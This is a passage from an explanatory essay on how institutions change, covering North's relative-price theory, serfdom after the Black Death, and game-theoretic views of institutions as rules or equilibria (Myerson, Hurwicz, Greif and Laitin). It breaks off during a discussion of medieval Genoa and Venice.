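Lords first tried to keep the old terms by turning to a higher rule. The crown issued an ordinance in 1349 and a statute in 1351 that limited wages and made it easier to recover runaway serfs. These laws did little for the lord of the two manors. In 1353 his court named twelve serfs who had left without permission, and Raven found only two who came back to pay for it, one after four years and the other after seven. In 1355 the court ordered thirteen serfs to take on vacant land. Four years later, one of them was working as a carpenter in a nearby village,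 and another had found a job with a clergyman close enough to the lord to become an executor of the lord's will.

Competition between lords undermined the policy, since each gained by employing other lords' runaways and no law obliged him to send them back. On a Dorset manor belonging to the same family, harvest workers in the 1360s repeatedly got 7 pence a day instead of the 4 pence usual before the plague, and the higher wage was concealed in the manor's accounts. This fits North's description of many small bargains, though serfs in central Essex had unusually good opportunities to find other work.

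The change may have been much faster than North thought. According to the review *Bailey, The Decline of Serfdom in Late Medieval England*, Mark Bailey's 2014 book argues that serfdom had collapsed as a system of land tenure by about 1380. Lords who could not find tenants on the old terms leased the land for money, at first as a stopgap. The reviewer finds much of this persuasive but points out that the rebels of 1381 still cared a great deal about ending serfdom, and that land law seems to have changed little before the fifteenth century. In *Serfdom in medieval England* (2025), Bailey argues that English serfdom was already weak before the plague. If so, the shortage of labour acted on a weaker institution than North's account suggests.

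#### Why scarce labour strengthened serfdom elsewhere

A harder problem for North is that labour also became scarce in eastern Europe, where serfdom grew harsher. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that scarcity gives landowners a stronger reason to use force. Suppose a labourer needs 4 units of grain a year to live. If the country is crowded, one more labourer adds little more than 4 units to the harvest, so a lord can hire one for about that much and doesn't need serfs. If a plague raises the value of an extra labourer to 10, competing lords bid wages up towards 10. A lord who can still hold a serf to 4 saves 6, so serfdom is worthwhile if guarding the serf costs less than 6.

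The cost of guarding serfs depends on what other lords do. *Was Domar Right?* (Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards, 2021) describes how landlords in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, obtained laws between 1450 and 1500 that let them demand more labour and restrict their serfs' movements. The state also made landlords return each other's runaways, which English law did not require. The paper compares Bohemian villages in 1757, all under the same political system, and finds that landlords extracted more forced labour where land was more plentiful relative to workers. The effect was modest for human labour alone and much larger when the work of serfs' animals was included.

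The same change in relative prices can therefore weaken serfdom or strengthen it. North could reply that the outcome depends on bargaining strength and on who controls the higher-level rules, both of which are part of his theory. In that case, the labour shortage explains only why lords and serfs wanted new terms, and which side got them depended on politics.

### Why customs outlast laws

A government can change a law overnight, but North thinks informal constraints, such as customs, usually take much longer to change. People learn them from earlier generations and follow them out of habit, and many customs continue to solve everyday problems regardless of the law. The old customs may conflict with the new law until people gradually work out new customs.

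Formal rules can also override a custom quickly. In the 1970s, liberal Democrats, whose numbers were growing in the US House of Representatives, adopted a "Bill of Rights" for subcommittees that ended informal arrangements favouring conservative Southerners.

Informal constraints such as customs tend to change after formal rules, but not always. English lords and serfs seem to have altered their practices well before the courts altered the law, and Chinese families gave up foot binding within a generation. North's sequence allows for such cases, since he says that people may ignore a rule that no longer suits them. He does not measure how long informal constraints typically lag.

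#### Revolutions

North thinks revolutions result from gridlock, though he does not offer a full theory of them. Two groups may fail to reach a compromise that would benefit both, either because they have no institutions for settling disputes or because their leaders would lose their followers if they made concessions. Suppose a settlement would create benefits of 100. If one leader needs at least 60 to keep his followers and the other needs at least 50, no division will satisfy both, even if fighting would leave everyone with less.

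Neither group can usually win alone, so each looks for allies. Each also needs people to take risks for its cause when they could leave the fighting to others, and North thinks only strong ideological conviction will persuade enough of them. After victory, the allies no longer have a common enemy and tend to quarrel over the rewards. Conviction also tends to fade, so people become less willing to make sacrifices, and rules that depend on their enthusiasm break down.

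Meanwhile, most of the old customs survive. The new rulers have to adapt some of their laws to these customs, and some customs change to fit the new laws, so the result is much less revolutionary than the leaders promised. North's examples include the United States, where colonial law, local government and contracts made before the war largely survived independence.

The American case is an easy one for North's argument because many of the revolutionaries wanted to preserve the institutions they had, so Russia is a better test. As North would expect, the Bolsheviks retreated from their principles in 1921, when their New Economic Policy allowed some private trade. But they returned to orthodoxy with the first five-year plan in 1928, and the system they built lasted until 1991. North says that some informal constraints survived even this revolution. Some surely did, but some customs survive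 every revolution, so their survival does not show that the change was smaller than it looked.

### The antislavery movement

Serfdom declined in England after a large change in the price of labour, but slavery in the United States was still profitable when the Civil War began, so North does not think relative prices alone can explain why slavery ended. He attributes much of the change to a growing revulsion at the idea of owning another person. Politicians used the issue for their own purposes, but they could do so only because many people felt strongly about it.

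He still uses a kind of price to explain why this revulsion had such an effect. Suppose ending slavery would cost a British voter £10, perhaps by making sugar more expensive, and his vote has one chance in 10,000 of deciding the matter. Voting according to his conscience then has an expected cost of £0.001, about a quarter of an old penny. A planter who frees his own slaves loses their whole value. Elections therefore let people act on their convictions at little cost to themselves while imposing an enormous cost on slave owners, who had no practical way to pay millions of voters to change their minds. North adds that Britain compensated its slave owners, and that the American outcome might have been very different if the northern states had foreseen the cost of the war.

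This helps explain a puzzle from *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Asterisk's interview about abolition. Many people were horrified when they learned about the Atlantic slave trade, yet did nothing about it. If North is right, some of them needed a way to act that required less sacrifice, rather than a stronger conviction.

But people sometimes support a cause even when it is expensive. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, treat Britain's sixty-year campaign against the slave trade as a rare case of a state bearing heavy costs for a moral goal. At its peak around 1850, the campaign occupied over 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). It freed about 150,000 people but reduced the trade only modestly. The trade fell sharply after Brazil outlawed it in 1850.

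North could answer that even an expensive campaign costs each voter little, and he accepts that people make large sacrifices for their beliefs. The length of the campaign still matters, because after a few decades the British public almost certainly knew about the expense. Voting let people act on a conviction at little expense to themselves, which explains how the conviction came to influence policy but not why so many people acquired it. North says nobody yet understands what makes an idea catch on.

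### Whether relative prices explain too much

North's list of relative prices is so long that few changes fall outside it, and he adds that learning alters the relative prices people perceive. People who try to change a rule presumably think the change is worthwhile, so every deliberate reform counts as a response to perceived prices. Even the antislavery movement could count as one, since elections lowered the price of acting on a conviction. No past event could contradict the theory when it is used this way.

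A narrower version relies on prices that historians can measure independently. North's early view was of this kind. It came from the economist Harold Demsetz and held that institutions appear once their benefits exceed their costs. In Demsetz's main example, as Telles recounts it, the Montagnais people of eastern Canada had developed exclusive rights to hunt beaver by the early eighteenth century, as the fur trade made the animals more valuable. Economists later called this theory naive because it left out politics.

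Historians can also measure the price of labour after the Black Death, but it rose both where serfdom declined and where it intensified. To predict the direction of change, one has to know who can enforce the rules. One could then predict that scarce labour will weaken serfdom where lords poach each other's workers and strengthen it where the state makes lords return runaways. This version is more useful because evidence could show it to be wrong. In *Institutions and Credible Commitment*, North warned economists advising eastern Europe after communism that freeing prices would not automatically produce the institutions a market needs.

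North gives beliefs a larger role in his 2005 book. People form beliefs about how their society works and how it should work, and those with power build institutions that reflect these beliefs. The resulting policies change the society, often in ways nobody intended, and people may then revise their beliefs and try again. In his 1990 book, North already argued that people interpret price changes through their existing ideas. In the later book, he treats changes in belief as a source of change in their own right and tries to explain how beliefs arise from sources such as culture, everyday experience and formal learning.

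North illustrates the process with the Soviet Union. Its leaders saw that heavy industry was growing and agriculture was doing badly, but for decades they looked for remedies compatible with Marxism. Leaders with different beliefs might have responded to the same failures by giving land back to farmers. Beliefs can therefore explain why two governments react differently to the same prices, which the narrow version of the earlier theory cannot explain.

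North also insists that people change institutions on purpose, because they expect certain results, whereas Young's players depart from a convention by accident or for reasons outside the model. North's account is more realistic about a legislature or a revolutionary party, but it is much less precise, since he does not say how strong a belief must be or how many people must share it before an institution changes.

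Beliefs can also be used to explain any change after the fact, unless there is evidence that people held them beforehand. There is plenty of such evidence for the Soviet Union, because Marxists had published their views on property long before 1917. But the Bolsheviks set those views aside in 1921 and acted on them again in 1928, and North's theory does not predict when necessity will prevail over belief.

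## Whether institutions are rules or equilibria

A fine of 25 for aggression would make everyone on Myerson's poor island friendly if officials collected it. North's definition of institutions as humanly devised rules does not explain why officials would collect the fine. An official and an aggressor would both gain if the aggressor paid the official a bribe of 10 instead. The islanders could hire inspectors to watch the officials, but the inspectors could take bribes too.

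The main objection to the view that institutions are rules is that it moves the problem of enforcement back a level without solving it. Greif and Kingston (2011), in *Institutions: Rules or Equilibria?*, find this problem in the work of the economist Yoram Barzel. Barzel supposed that before people create a state, they create a way to act together to overthrow it if it robs them, but he simply assumed that this arrangement would work.

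Other theorists therefore identify institutions with equilibria, in which each person, including police officers and judges, has a reason to act as they do given how the others behave. Shepsle (2016), in *The Rules of the Game*, contrasts North, who takes the rules as given and asks how people will behave under them, with Andrew Schotter and Randall Calvert, who treat the rules as part of a wider equilibrium. Calvert wrote that there is "no separate animal that we can identify as an institution".

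Speed limits show the appeal of treating institutions as equilibria. The legal limit on highways in Massachusetts is 65 miles an hour, but Greif and Kingston report that drivers widely ignore it. The police sometimes stop cars doing 85 but never cars doing 68. Someone who treats institutions as rules could say that drivers obey an unwritten limit of 75, but this only names the behaviour without explaining it. On the equilibrium view, people drive a little too fast because they expect the police to let them.

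But then it is unclear what the number on the sign does. If drivers respond only to what the police do, legislators have no reason to write traffic laws. In practice people fight hard over the wording of laws, and drivers would probably go faster if the sign said 75.

Przeworski raises another difficulty in *The Last Instance*. If institutions merely result from the conditions in which people live, they can't explain anything that those conditions don't already explain. He imagines a basketball game between a team of seven-foot players and a team whose players are barely over five feet. The rules treat both teams alike, but height decides the result, and if the tall players also choose the rules, they will not agree to lower one of the baskets. This objection is strong where conditions allow only one equilibrium, but weaker for Myerson's two islands, which have the same payoffs and differ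 only in what people expect.

### The ownership game

Myerson uses a game about a valuable object to show how a rule can matter when nobody enforces it. The object is worth *V* = 99, and each player loses *c* = 1 if they fight over it.

| | Player 2 claims | Player 2 defers |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 claims** | −1, −1 | 99, 0 |
| **Player 1 defers** | 0, 99 | 0, 0 |

As before, it is a strict equilibrium for either player to claim and the other to defer. Myerson interprets the claimant as the owner.

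To find the third equilibrium, let *d* be the probability that the other player defers. Claiming then has an expected payoff of

99*d* − (1 − *d*) = 100*d* − 1.

Deferring always gives 0, so a player will randomize only if *d* is 1/100. In general, each player defers with probability *c*/(*V* + *c*) and claims with probability *V*/(*V* + *c*), which is 99% here.

Myerson takes this equilibrium to represent unclear ownership. The players fight in about 98% of meetings, and exactly one of them claims the object in about 2%. Each player's expected payoff is

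(0.99 × 0.01 × 99) − (0.99 × 0.99 × 1) = 0.9801 − 0.9801 = 0.

Each player's expected payoff has to be zero, because a player can always get 0 by deferring and is willing to randomize only if claiming is worth the same. If the loss from a fight were 99 instead of 1, each player would claim only half the time, but their expected payoffs would still be zero.

Real disputes can also drag on. In *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, Myerson models two people arguing over $20, at a cost of $1 each per minute, until one gives up. In the equilibrium that corresponds to unclear ownership, each gives up with a probability of about 4.8% every minute. The argument lasts almost ten minutes on average, so the expected cost of arguing cancels out the expected gain.

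The $20 example comes from a question that the economist Kaushik Basu asked about taxis. A visitor to a city pays her driver after getting out, although she will never see him again. If she pays to avoid a fight, why doesn't the driver use the same threat against a passing pedestrian? The two people have the same options and payoffs in both cases. Myerson answers that a shared idea of what people owe each other selects one equilibrium for the passenger and another for the pedestrian. He deliberately leaves out the police, because if he included them he would have to explain why a policeman arrests passengers who refuse to pay but not pedestrians who refuse.

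### How an arbitrator can assign property without force

Suppose neither player knows who owns the object, so they ask a friend, who tosses a coin and names player 1. The friend cannot punish anyone, but player 2 does better by deferring if she now expects player 1 to claim the object, and player 1 does better by claiming it if he expects her to defer. Myerson calls this focal arbitration. Before the toss, each player has an even chance of getting 99, so arbitration is worth 49.5 to each, compared with nothing if ownership stays unclear.

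With these payoffs, however, the loser defers only if she is very sure that the winner will claim. If player 2 thinks that he will do so with probability *r*, claiming the object herself gives her an expected payoff of 99 − 100*r*, so she defers only if *r* is above 99%. If a fight gave her a payoff of −99, she would defer as soon as she thought him more than 50% likely to claim. Arbitrators who cannot use force should therefore succeed more often when a fight would do more damage relative to the value of the prize.

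The loser may also look for another arbitrator. If a chief can overrule the friend, player 2 will take her case to the chief, and player 1 can no longer count on her to defer. The players need to agree on who has the right to decide and when a decision is final. Myerson suggests that oracles could meet this need. If everybody believes that a god will answer a question only once, the loser has nobody left to appeal to.

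An arbitrator can influence what people do only by directing them to an equilibrium. In another of Myerson's examples, people wearing name tags sit in a circle, and each writes down one person's name. If they all write the same name, the person named gets $200 and everyone else gets $100. Just before they write, a stranger puts a crown on somebody's head, and they may well all choose that person. But if each player instead got $100 every time anybody wrote his name, everyone would write his own name regardless of the crown.

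### Leaders and legitimacy

If people on an island play the ownership game every day, custom may settle most of their meetings, and a leader can settle the rest. In Myerson's account, a leader is a focal arbitrator for a whole society, and legitimacy is whatever leads people to recognise him as one, such as royal birth or an election. Choosing a leader is also a coordination problem, since each islander wants to recognise the person everyone else recognises. Once the islanders agree on a leader, they can use him to solve many other coordination problems.

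Myerson argues that islands with such authorities would waste less on fighting, support more people and eventually colonise the islands without them. This could explain why nearly every society has some kind of authority. But if competition between societies reliably eliminated bad equilibria, few places would resemble Myerson's aggressive island.

A leader with the power to assign property may use it to enrich himself. His subjects can discourage this by making their recognition conditional on his behaviour. Greif and Kingston summarise Barry Weingast's account of how this happened in seventeenth-century England. The Tories at first supported King James while he ignored the interests of the Whigs, who were too weak to depose him alone. When he began to infringe the Tories' rights as well, the two parties combined to replace him. They then drew up a new constitution that stated what a king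 must not do. In Weingast's view, the document mattered because it coordinated resistance. Each party, and the king himself, could now expect both parties to resist if he broke one of the stated limits.

This is a good explanation of what written rules do, but it still relies on the threat that people will treat a leader differently if he breaks his promises. Myerson uses two small games to show how such a threat can be credible. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma, two friendly players get 30 each and two aggressive players get 20 each. If only one is aggressive, he gets 50 and the other gets nothing. If this were the only game, both would be aggressive. But suppose the same two people will play the friendly-or-aggressive game afterwards. They can plan to be friendly in the second game if both were friendly in the first, and aggressive otherwise. Someone who is aggressive in the first game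 then gains 20 at once but loses 30 later, so both remain friendly throughout.

The threat is credible because mutual aggression is an equilibrium of the second game. The equilibrium that keeps one island poor can therefore help people elsewhere trust each other. But after an aggressive first game, both players would be better off if they forgave each other and were friendly in the second. If they expect to do that, the threat won't deter anyone.

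In *Fundamental theory of institutions*, Myerson (2009) argues that only the promise of large future rewards can deter high officials from abusing their power, and that a leader must be credibly committed to paying them. An official who doubts that the leader will keep this promise has little reason to refuse a bribe.

### Rules of the game as conventions

Young proposed in 1996 that people choose the rules of a game the same way they choose a side of the road. The buyer and seller of a house take the standard contract for a house sale and fill in the blanks, instead of negotiating over every contract they could write. Young thinks that most dealings have a customary form like this, which grew out of many people trying different ones.

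In Young's model, each person names a set of rules. If they all name the same set, they play by it, and otherwise they do not interact in that period. Agreeing on the rules is therefore a pure coordination game, and North's rules become conventions that evolve through a form of adaptive play. The three arrangements for property in marriage are an example.

Suppose the islanders can live with a court, which leaves each of them 30 a day after they pay for it, or without one, which leaves each 20. People who disagree about the rules avoid each other and get nothing. Someone used to the court will give it up only if at least 60% of the others reject it, while someone used to having no court will accept one if 40% of the others want it. The court is therefore the stochastically stable convention, and the islanders have the better rules most of the time in the long run.

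This is much more optimistic than North's account, mainly because Young assumes that people can walk away. A medieval serf who disliked his lord's terms could not refuse to deal with him. On the island too, someone who rejects the court will still meet his neighbours, and can earn 40 by being aggressive towards a friendly one.

Young also assumes that each set of rules leads to exactly one equilibrium, so people who name a set of rules know which equilibrium they will get. This is not true of the friendly-or-aggressive game, because two people can agree that they are playing it and still not know whether to be friendly. Where the assumption holds, the model offers another explanation of what written rules do. A standard contract lets each side know which game the other expects to play.

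### Hurwicz's true game

Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), describes the enforcement problem in general terms. He calls the strategies that the rules permit legal and all others illegal, and his "true game" contains both. Economists who call a Nash equilibrium self-enforcing have often checked only that nobody gains by switching to another legal strategy. A bidder at an auction may gain nothing from changing his bid but a lot from bribing the auctioneer. Hurwicz therefore denies that an equilibrium of the legal game enforces itself.

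His title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who joked that a husband could not solve his problems by having his wife guarded, because nobody could trust the guards. If every guard needs another guard, the chain never ends. Hurwicz offers several ways to end it:

- Some enforcement needs no guards, such as spikes in a car park that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit.
- Voters can dismiss officials who tolerate corruption below them.
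- Ambitious officials may expose corruption to advance their careers. In one agency, staff who took bribes passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs, until higher judicial officials organised a sting.
- Some people, whom Hurwicz calls intervenors, have both the power to stop abuses and a sincere wish to do so. He thinks they may be rare.
- Guards can watch each other in a circle. If the guard who looks after the treasure also keeps an eye on the last guard in the chain, nobody goes unwatched.

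Having the guards watch each other in a circle removes the need for an infinite chain of guards, but Hurwicz assumes that each guard watches effectively. Three guards who divide the treasure and ignore each other's thefts could also be in equilibrium, because a guard who reported the others would lose his share and might find nobody willing to act on his report. So honest enforcement is possible, but only if the guards expect it of each other.

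### Institutions as curb sets

Myerson uses chess to show that an institution is not quite the same as one equilibrium of the true game. A chess player could grab the other player's king at any time, but doing so would damage his reputation. The rules of chess therefore depend on an equilibrium in a larger game. But that equilibrium would also have to specify how each person plays chess, while the rules only limit what players do, so people can play badly without breaking them.

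Myerson therefore represents an institution as a set of permitted strategies. Let *Sᵢ* be the set of all strategies that player *i* could use in the true game, and let *Lᵢ* be the nonempty subset that the rules permit. The permitted strategies form a curb set if, whenever any player *i* is certain that the others will use permitted strategies, all of his best replies in *Sᵢ* are in *Lᵢ*, whatever else he believes about the others. Kaushik Basu and Jörgen Weibull introduced curb sets, short for "closed under rational behaviour", in 1991.

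Suppose one person hides a coin in her left or right hand and another guesses which. The winner gets 10 and the loser 0. Either player can also break the rules by grabbing the coin. Each cell lists the hider's payoff first.

| | Guess left | Guess right | Grab |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hide left** | 0, 10 | 10, 0 | 0, 4 |
| **Hide right** | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 0, 4 |
| **Grab** | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Whichever hand the guesser thinks is more likely to hold the coin, guessing that hand wins with a probability of at least one half, so it is worth at least 5, while grabbing is worth only 4. The same is true for the hider. The four combinations of hiding and guessing are therefore a curb set, although no pair of definite choices within it is an equilibrium. Mutual grabbing is another curb set, because a player who expects the other to grab gets 2 by grabbing and 0 by following the rules.

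Now suppose that grabbing the coin from someone who follows the rules is worth 6 instead of 4. In the equilibrium of the legal game, each player picks a side at random and expects 5. Neither gains by hiding or guessing differently, but either would gain by grabbing, so the legal strategies are no longer a curb set. This example illustrates Hurwicz's objection.

A single combination of strategies is a curb set exactly when it is a strict equilibrium. Myerson writes that any equilibrium in which no player randomizes is a curb set, but this fails if a player has another equally good reply, because that reply lies outside the set. The set of everything that players could do is always a curb set, so the definition is informative only for smaller sets.

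Because a society can have several curb sets, focal points can select an institution just as they select an equilibrium. In the original coin game, suppose a player thinks the other will follow the rules with probability *r*, choosing either side at random if he does. Following the rules is worth 5*r* and grabbing is worth 4*r* + 2(1 − *r*), so the player follows the rules only if *r* is above two-thirds, the same confidence an islander needs to be friendly.

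Under this strict definition, nobody who expects the others to obey the rules can ever have a reason to break them. The legal speed limit in Massachusetts fails this test, yet it presumably has some influence on how fast people drive. Muthoo and Shepsle (2017), in *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change*, ask whether rules are too wobbly a foundation for the study of institutions, given that people break, reinterpret and revise them. Curb sets do not resolve this question, because they describe only institutions whose rules everyone has reason to obey.

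### Two attempts to combine the views

Greif and Kingston regard the two views as complementary but give priority to people's motives. In their account, rules coordinate expectations, and people comply because of how they expect others to behave. Rules also define categories. Traders cannot punish cheating until they agree on what counts as cheating, and drivers cannot treat pedestrians differently by age unless they can see how old the pedestrians are.

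Greif's research on the Maghribi traders, a network of Jewish merchants in the eleventh century, shows how people can have a reason to punish cheats. A merchant whom the network had expelled for cheating had no reputation left to lose, so anyone who hired him could expect him to cheat again. Each trader who expected the others to avoid the cheat therefore had a selfish reason to do the same, so the rule against hiring cheats needed no separate enforcer.

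Greif and Kingston do not explain why some new rules change people's expectations and others do not. They say that a formal rule may have no effect if it does not describe a self-enforcing pattern of behaviour. But a law telling the aggressive islanders to be friendly would describe an equilibrium, and it would still fail unless it made each of them more than two-thirds confident that the others would be friendly. Greif and Kingston admit that research on how rules combine what many people know is at an early stage. Their account also risks the fault they find in explanations that rely on unwritten rules, because nobody can observe expectations directly and a historian can always use them to explain puzzling behaviour. They reduce this risk by asking researchers to model the players, the payoffs and what each player can observe.

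In *Institutions, rules, and equilibria*, Hindriks and Guala (2014) define institutions as "rules in equilibrium". Their definition requires a coordination game with several equilibria, strategies that depend on a shared signal, and some symbolic representation of those strategies. In the ownership game, for example, the signal could be who arrived first. Each player follows the rule "claim if you were first, and otherwise defer", and neither gains by breaking it if the other follows it. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. If each player is first half the time, both average 49.5, as they do when a friend tosses a coin.

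If an institution must involve a symbol, animals do not have institutions. Male speckled wood butterflies compete for patches of sunlight on the forest floor, and the one that was there first nearly always wins. They behave as if they respected property, but they cannot adopt a different rule, whereas people can describe their rule in words and replace it. Requiring an institution to be an equilibrium also rules out laws that are no longer applied. A law of 1799 forbade French women to wear trousers. It was still on the books in 2010, when ten ministers proposed repealing it, but the authorities had long since stopped trying to apply it.

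Binmore (2015), in *Institutions, rules and equilibria*, replies that Lewis's theory of convention is more fundamental and that ordinary Nash equilibrium is the right concept. The difference is small in the ownership game, because "claim if you were first" is an ordinary Nash equilibrium if the description of the game includes players seeing who arrived first.

A more serious problem is that Hindriks and Guala deny that hunting hare in the stag hunt is an institution. They argue that a hare hunter is sure of a minimum payoff and need not pay attention to anyone else. But he would do better to hunt stag if he expected the others to, so his choice depends on his expectations. Aggression on Myerson's poor island depends on expectations in the same way. Hindriks and Guala's definition would exclude it, although it is the kind of lasting bad arrangement that North and Young want to explain.

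Hindriks and Guala also leave the sense of obligation unexplained. The philosopher John Searle holds that institutions consist of rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C", such as "these bills count as money in the United States". Hindriks and Guala answer that a word like "property" is only convenient shorthand. "Whoever occupies land first owns it" and "an owner has the right to use the land" together amount to "whoever occupies land first has the right to use it". This rewording removes "property" but keeps "right". In equilibrium the second person to arrive will stay away, but that does not show that she would wrong the first by coming in. Hindriks and Guala acknowledge that some philosophers think preferences and beliefs cannot account for obligation, but they set the question aside.

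Hodgson (2015) objects in *On defining institutions* that defining institutions is a different task from analysing them, and that definitions should not usually depend on how people end up behaving. If a law counts as an institution only while people follow it, a researcher studying why rules fail has to know whether the law works before deciding whether to call it an institution.

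## How an institution can undermine itself: Greif and Laitin

If an institution is an equilibrium, everyone in it is doing the best they can given what the others do, so nobody has a reason to start changing it. Change has to come from outside, such as from a plague, an invasion or one of North's changes in relative prices. Greif once explained change this way. According to a review that Pollock quotes in *Is Game Theory of Any Value for the Historical Analysis of Institutions?*, Greif's 1993 study of the Maghribi traders held that a change in transport costs or in what merchants could observe might end the old equilibrium and lead to a new one.

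Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, suggest that the behaviour an institution produces may slowly alter the conditions that keep the institution in place. The institution can then last for generations and collapse after a small shock, or without one.

Laitin is a political scientist, and part of the paper is a reply to historical institutionalists, scholars in his field who study institutions over decades or centuries. They often trace new institutions to "critical junctures", crises that destroy the old arrangements. Greif and Laitin think this explains change too easily, because it ignores what kept an institution going between crises. Kathleen Thelen, a historical institutionalist, had made the same complaint. She compared the parties that dominated Sweden and Italy after the Second World War. The Swedish party had kept its support through successful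 policies, so it could recruit new supporters after losing an election. The Italian party had relied on patronage, and it collapsed once it lost and scandals became public.

Pierson's work on increasing returns comes closer to what Greif and Laitin want, but they object that he does not identify which condition makes an institution easier to sustain. Payoffs alone can be a misleading guide to this. A state pension helps people live longer and gives them less reason to have children to support them in old age. As the number of pensioners per worker rises, the scheme becomes a worse bargain, but there are also more elderly voters to defend it.

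### Parameters, variables and quasi-parameters

In the usual analysis, a parameter is a condition that the players' behaviour does not affect, and a variable is something the game determines, such as that behaviour. Greif and Laitin add the quasi-parameter, a condition that players take as fixed in the short run but that their behaviour slowly changes. On Myerson's aggressive island, the quality of the soil is a parameter, and how people treat each other is a variable. The payoff of 20 that two aggressors earn would be a quasi-parameter if the islanders gradually got better at living with aggression.

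An institution is self-reinforcing if its effect on quasi-parameters widens the range of conditions in which people would keep to it, and self-undermining if its effect narrows that range. If practice raised the payoff from mutual aggression, aggression would be self-reinforcing, because islanders would need more confidence in each other before being friendly.

People seldom respond to a small change in a quasi-parameter. Most cannot observe it or work out what it implies, so they rely on a familiar rule about how to behave. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who know only their own payoffs can learn to play an equilibrium, as long as their first guesses assign some probability to what the others will do. Greif and Laitin think players get those first guesses from shared rules. Once a rule works, people stop paying attention to why it works. Even somebody who notices that the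 conditions have changed will usually expect the others to go on as before, and so has a reason to do the same.

### A repeated game in which cooperation wears out

Greif and Laitin illustrate the mechanism with a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat indefinitely. All the letters stand for positive numbers, at least at the start.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | *b*, *b* | −*k*, *b* + *e* |
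| **Player 1 cheats** | *b* + *e*, −*k* | 0, 0 |

Suppose that each player cooperates until somebody cheats, and that both cheat forever afterwards. Let δ be the discount factor, which one can read as the probability of another round. By the same sum as for the merchant who could run off with the goods, cooperating is worth *b*/(1 − δ), while cheating brings in *b* + *e* once and nothing later. Cooperation therefore holds if

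δ ≥ *e*/(*b* + *e*).

In the ordinary version of the game, *b* never changes. Greif and Laitin let it rise or fall by a fixed amount each time the players cooperate, which makes it a quasi-parameter. Suppose *b* starts at 10, *e* and *k* are both 10, and δ is 0.6. The table shows how high δ must be for cooperation to hold.

| Round | *b* if it falls by 1 a round | δ needed | *b* if it rises by 1 a round | δ needed |
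|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.53 | 11 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.56 | 12 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.59 | 13 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.63 | 14 | 0.42 |

The players behave identically in both versions for four rounds. In the fifth, the δ needed to sustain cooperation in the declining version rises above 0.6, and cooperation ends at once. Someone watching only their behaviour would see a stable arrangement collapse for no apparent reason.

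The decline also makes cooperation more vulnerable to outside shocks. If δ fell to 0.55, cooperation would survive in the first round but end in the third round of the declining version. It would survive in the third round of the rising version.

All this assumes that in each round the players expect the current *b* to last. If they foresaw the decline, they would know that cooperation would fail in the fifth round. Then neither would have anything to lose by cheating in the fourth, so cooperation would fail there too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier round. Slow decay is therefore possible in this game only if the players do not foresee it. In practice, as Greif and Laitin note, people who foresee the decline may redesign the institution, and those who notice it first may have little reason to tell anyone.

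Greif and Laitin conclude that an institution that does not at least maintain itself must eventually fail. This follows in their model because *b* falls by the same amount every round, but it is not true in general. If *b* fell by 1, then by a half, then by a quarter and so on, it would never drop below 8. With δ at 0.6, cooperation would then last forever, even if the players foresaw the whole decline, although it would become slightly more fragile every round. Predicting a breakdown therefore requires knowing how far the erosion will go.

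### Genoa

Greif and Laitin's main comparison is between two Italian trading cities whose governments looked similar in the twelfth century. In both, an oligarchy of leading families chose leaders who were subject to the law.

The Genoese formed a commune around 1096 under consuls who represented the main clans. Each clan wanted to control the city but held back because its rivals were armed. This mutual deterrence left the clans free to cooperate in overseas trade, which made Genoa rich. But that wealth also made the city more worth controlling. The clans fortified their quarters, built up networks of clients and taught their members to avenge insults to the clan. Greif and Laitin treat the city's wealth, the clans' strength and patronage, and their members' loyalties as quasi-parameters.

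In the repeated game, cooperation gradually breaks down because its benefit shrinks, whereas in Genoa the benefit grew. The game can still describe Genoa, because the δ needed for peace depends only on the ratio of *b* to *e*. If trade raised *b* from 10 to 12 and *e*, the gain from attacking, from 10 to 20, the δ needed would rise from 0.5 to 0.625. Peace would then fail at a δ of 0.6, even though it was worth more to everyone than before. If trade had doubled both numbers, the δ needed would have stayed at 0.5.

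The evidence is mainly the timing of events. From 1154 the emperor Frederick Barbarossa tried to regain control of northern Italy. The threat kept the Genoese clans together, and they acquired possessions overseas and expanded their trade. In 1164 civil wars in Germany drew the emperor away. Genoa again faced little outside danger, as before 1154, but this time the clans went to war with each other. A Genoese chronicler blamed "the mutual envy of the many men who greatly wished to hold office". The fighting was at its worst between 1189 and 1194.

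This before-and-after comparison is the best evidence in the paper. The outside threat was about equally low in both periods, so something inside the city must have changed. The comparison cannot show which quasi-parameter mattered, because wealth, weapons and clan loyalty all seem to have grown together. Greif and Laitin are also partly guessing about the loyalties, and they qualify their claims with "arguably" and "most likely".

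In 1194 a later emperor, who needed Genoa's navy, used promises and threats to make the clans accept a new arrangement. Each year the city would hire an outsider, the podestà, to govern it with soldiers and judges he brought with him. The city paid him well at the end of a successful term. A clan that seized the city would have no reason to pay him, so he could be expected to side with whoever was attacked.

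Suppose one clan has a force of 5, its rival has 4 and the podestà has 2. The stronger clan can beat its rival alone but not its rival and the podestà together, so it keeps the peace. But each clan still gains by arming in case the arrangement fails. If both triple their forces, to 15 and 12, the weaker clan and the podestà together have only 14, and the stronger clan can beat them both.

According to Greif and Laitin, this is roughly what happened. The podestà brought peace and growth for a time, but the clans went on arming and recruiting. Families joined together in *alberghi*, clan-like alliances that took a common surname, and by the fifteenth century about thirty of these dominated the city. The clans had courted commoners as clients, and commoners had also made money in trade. They formed another faction, and the system eventually collapsed.

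### Venice

Venetian clans had fought for centuries over the office of Doge, the city's ruler. In the eleventh century, as Byzantine naval power declined and cooperation in trade became more valuable, the clans began to make the office less worth fighting over. Advisory councils limited the Doge's authority from 1032, and from 1172 he could not act against their advice.

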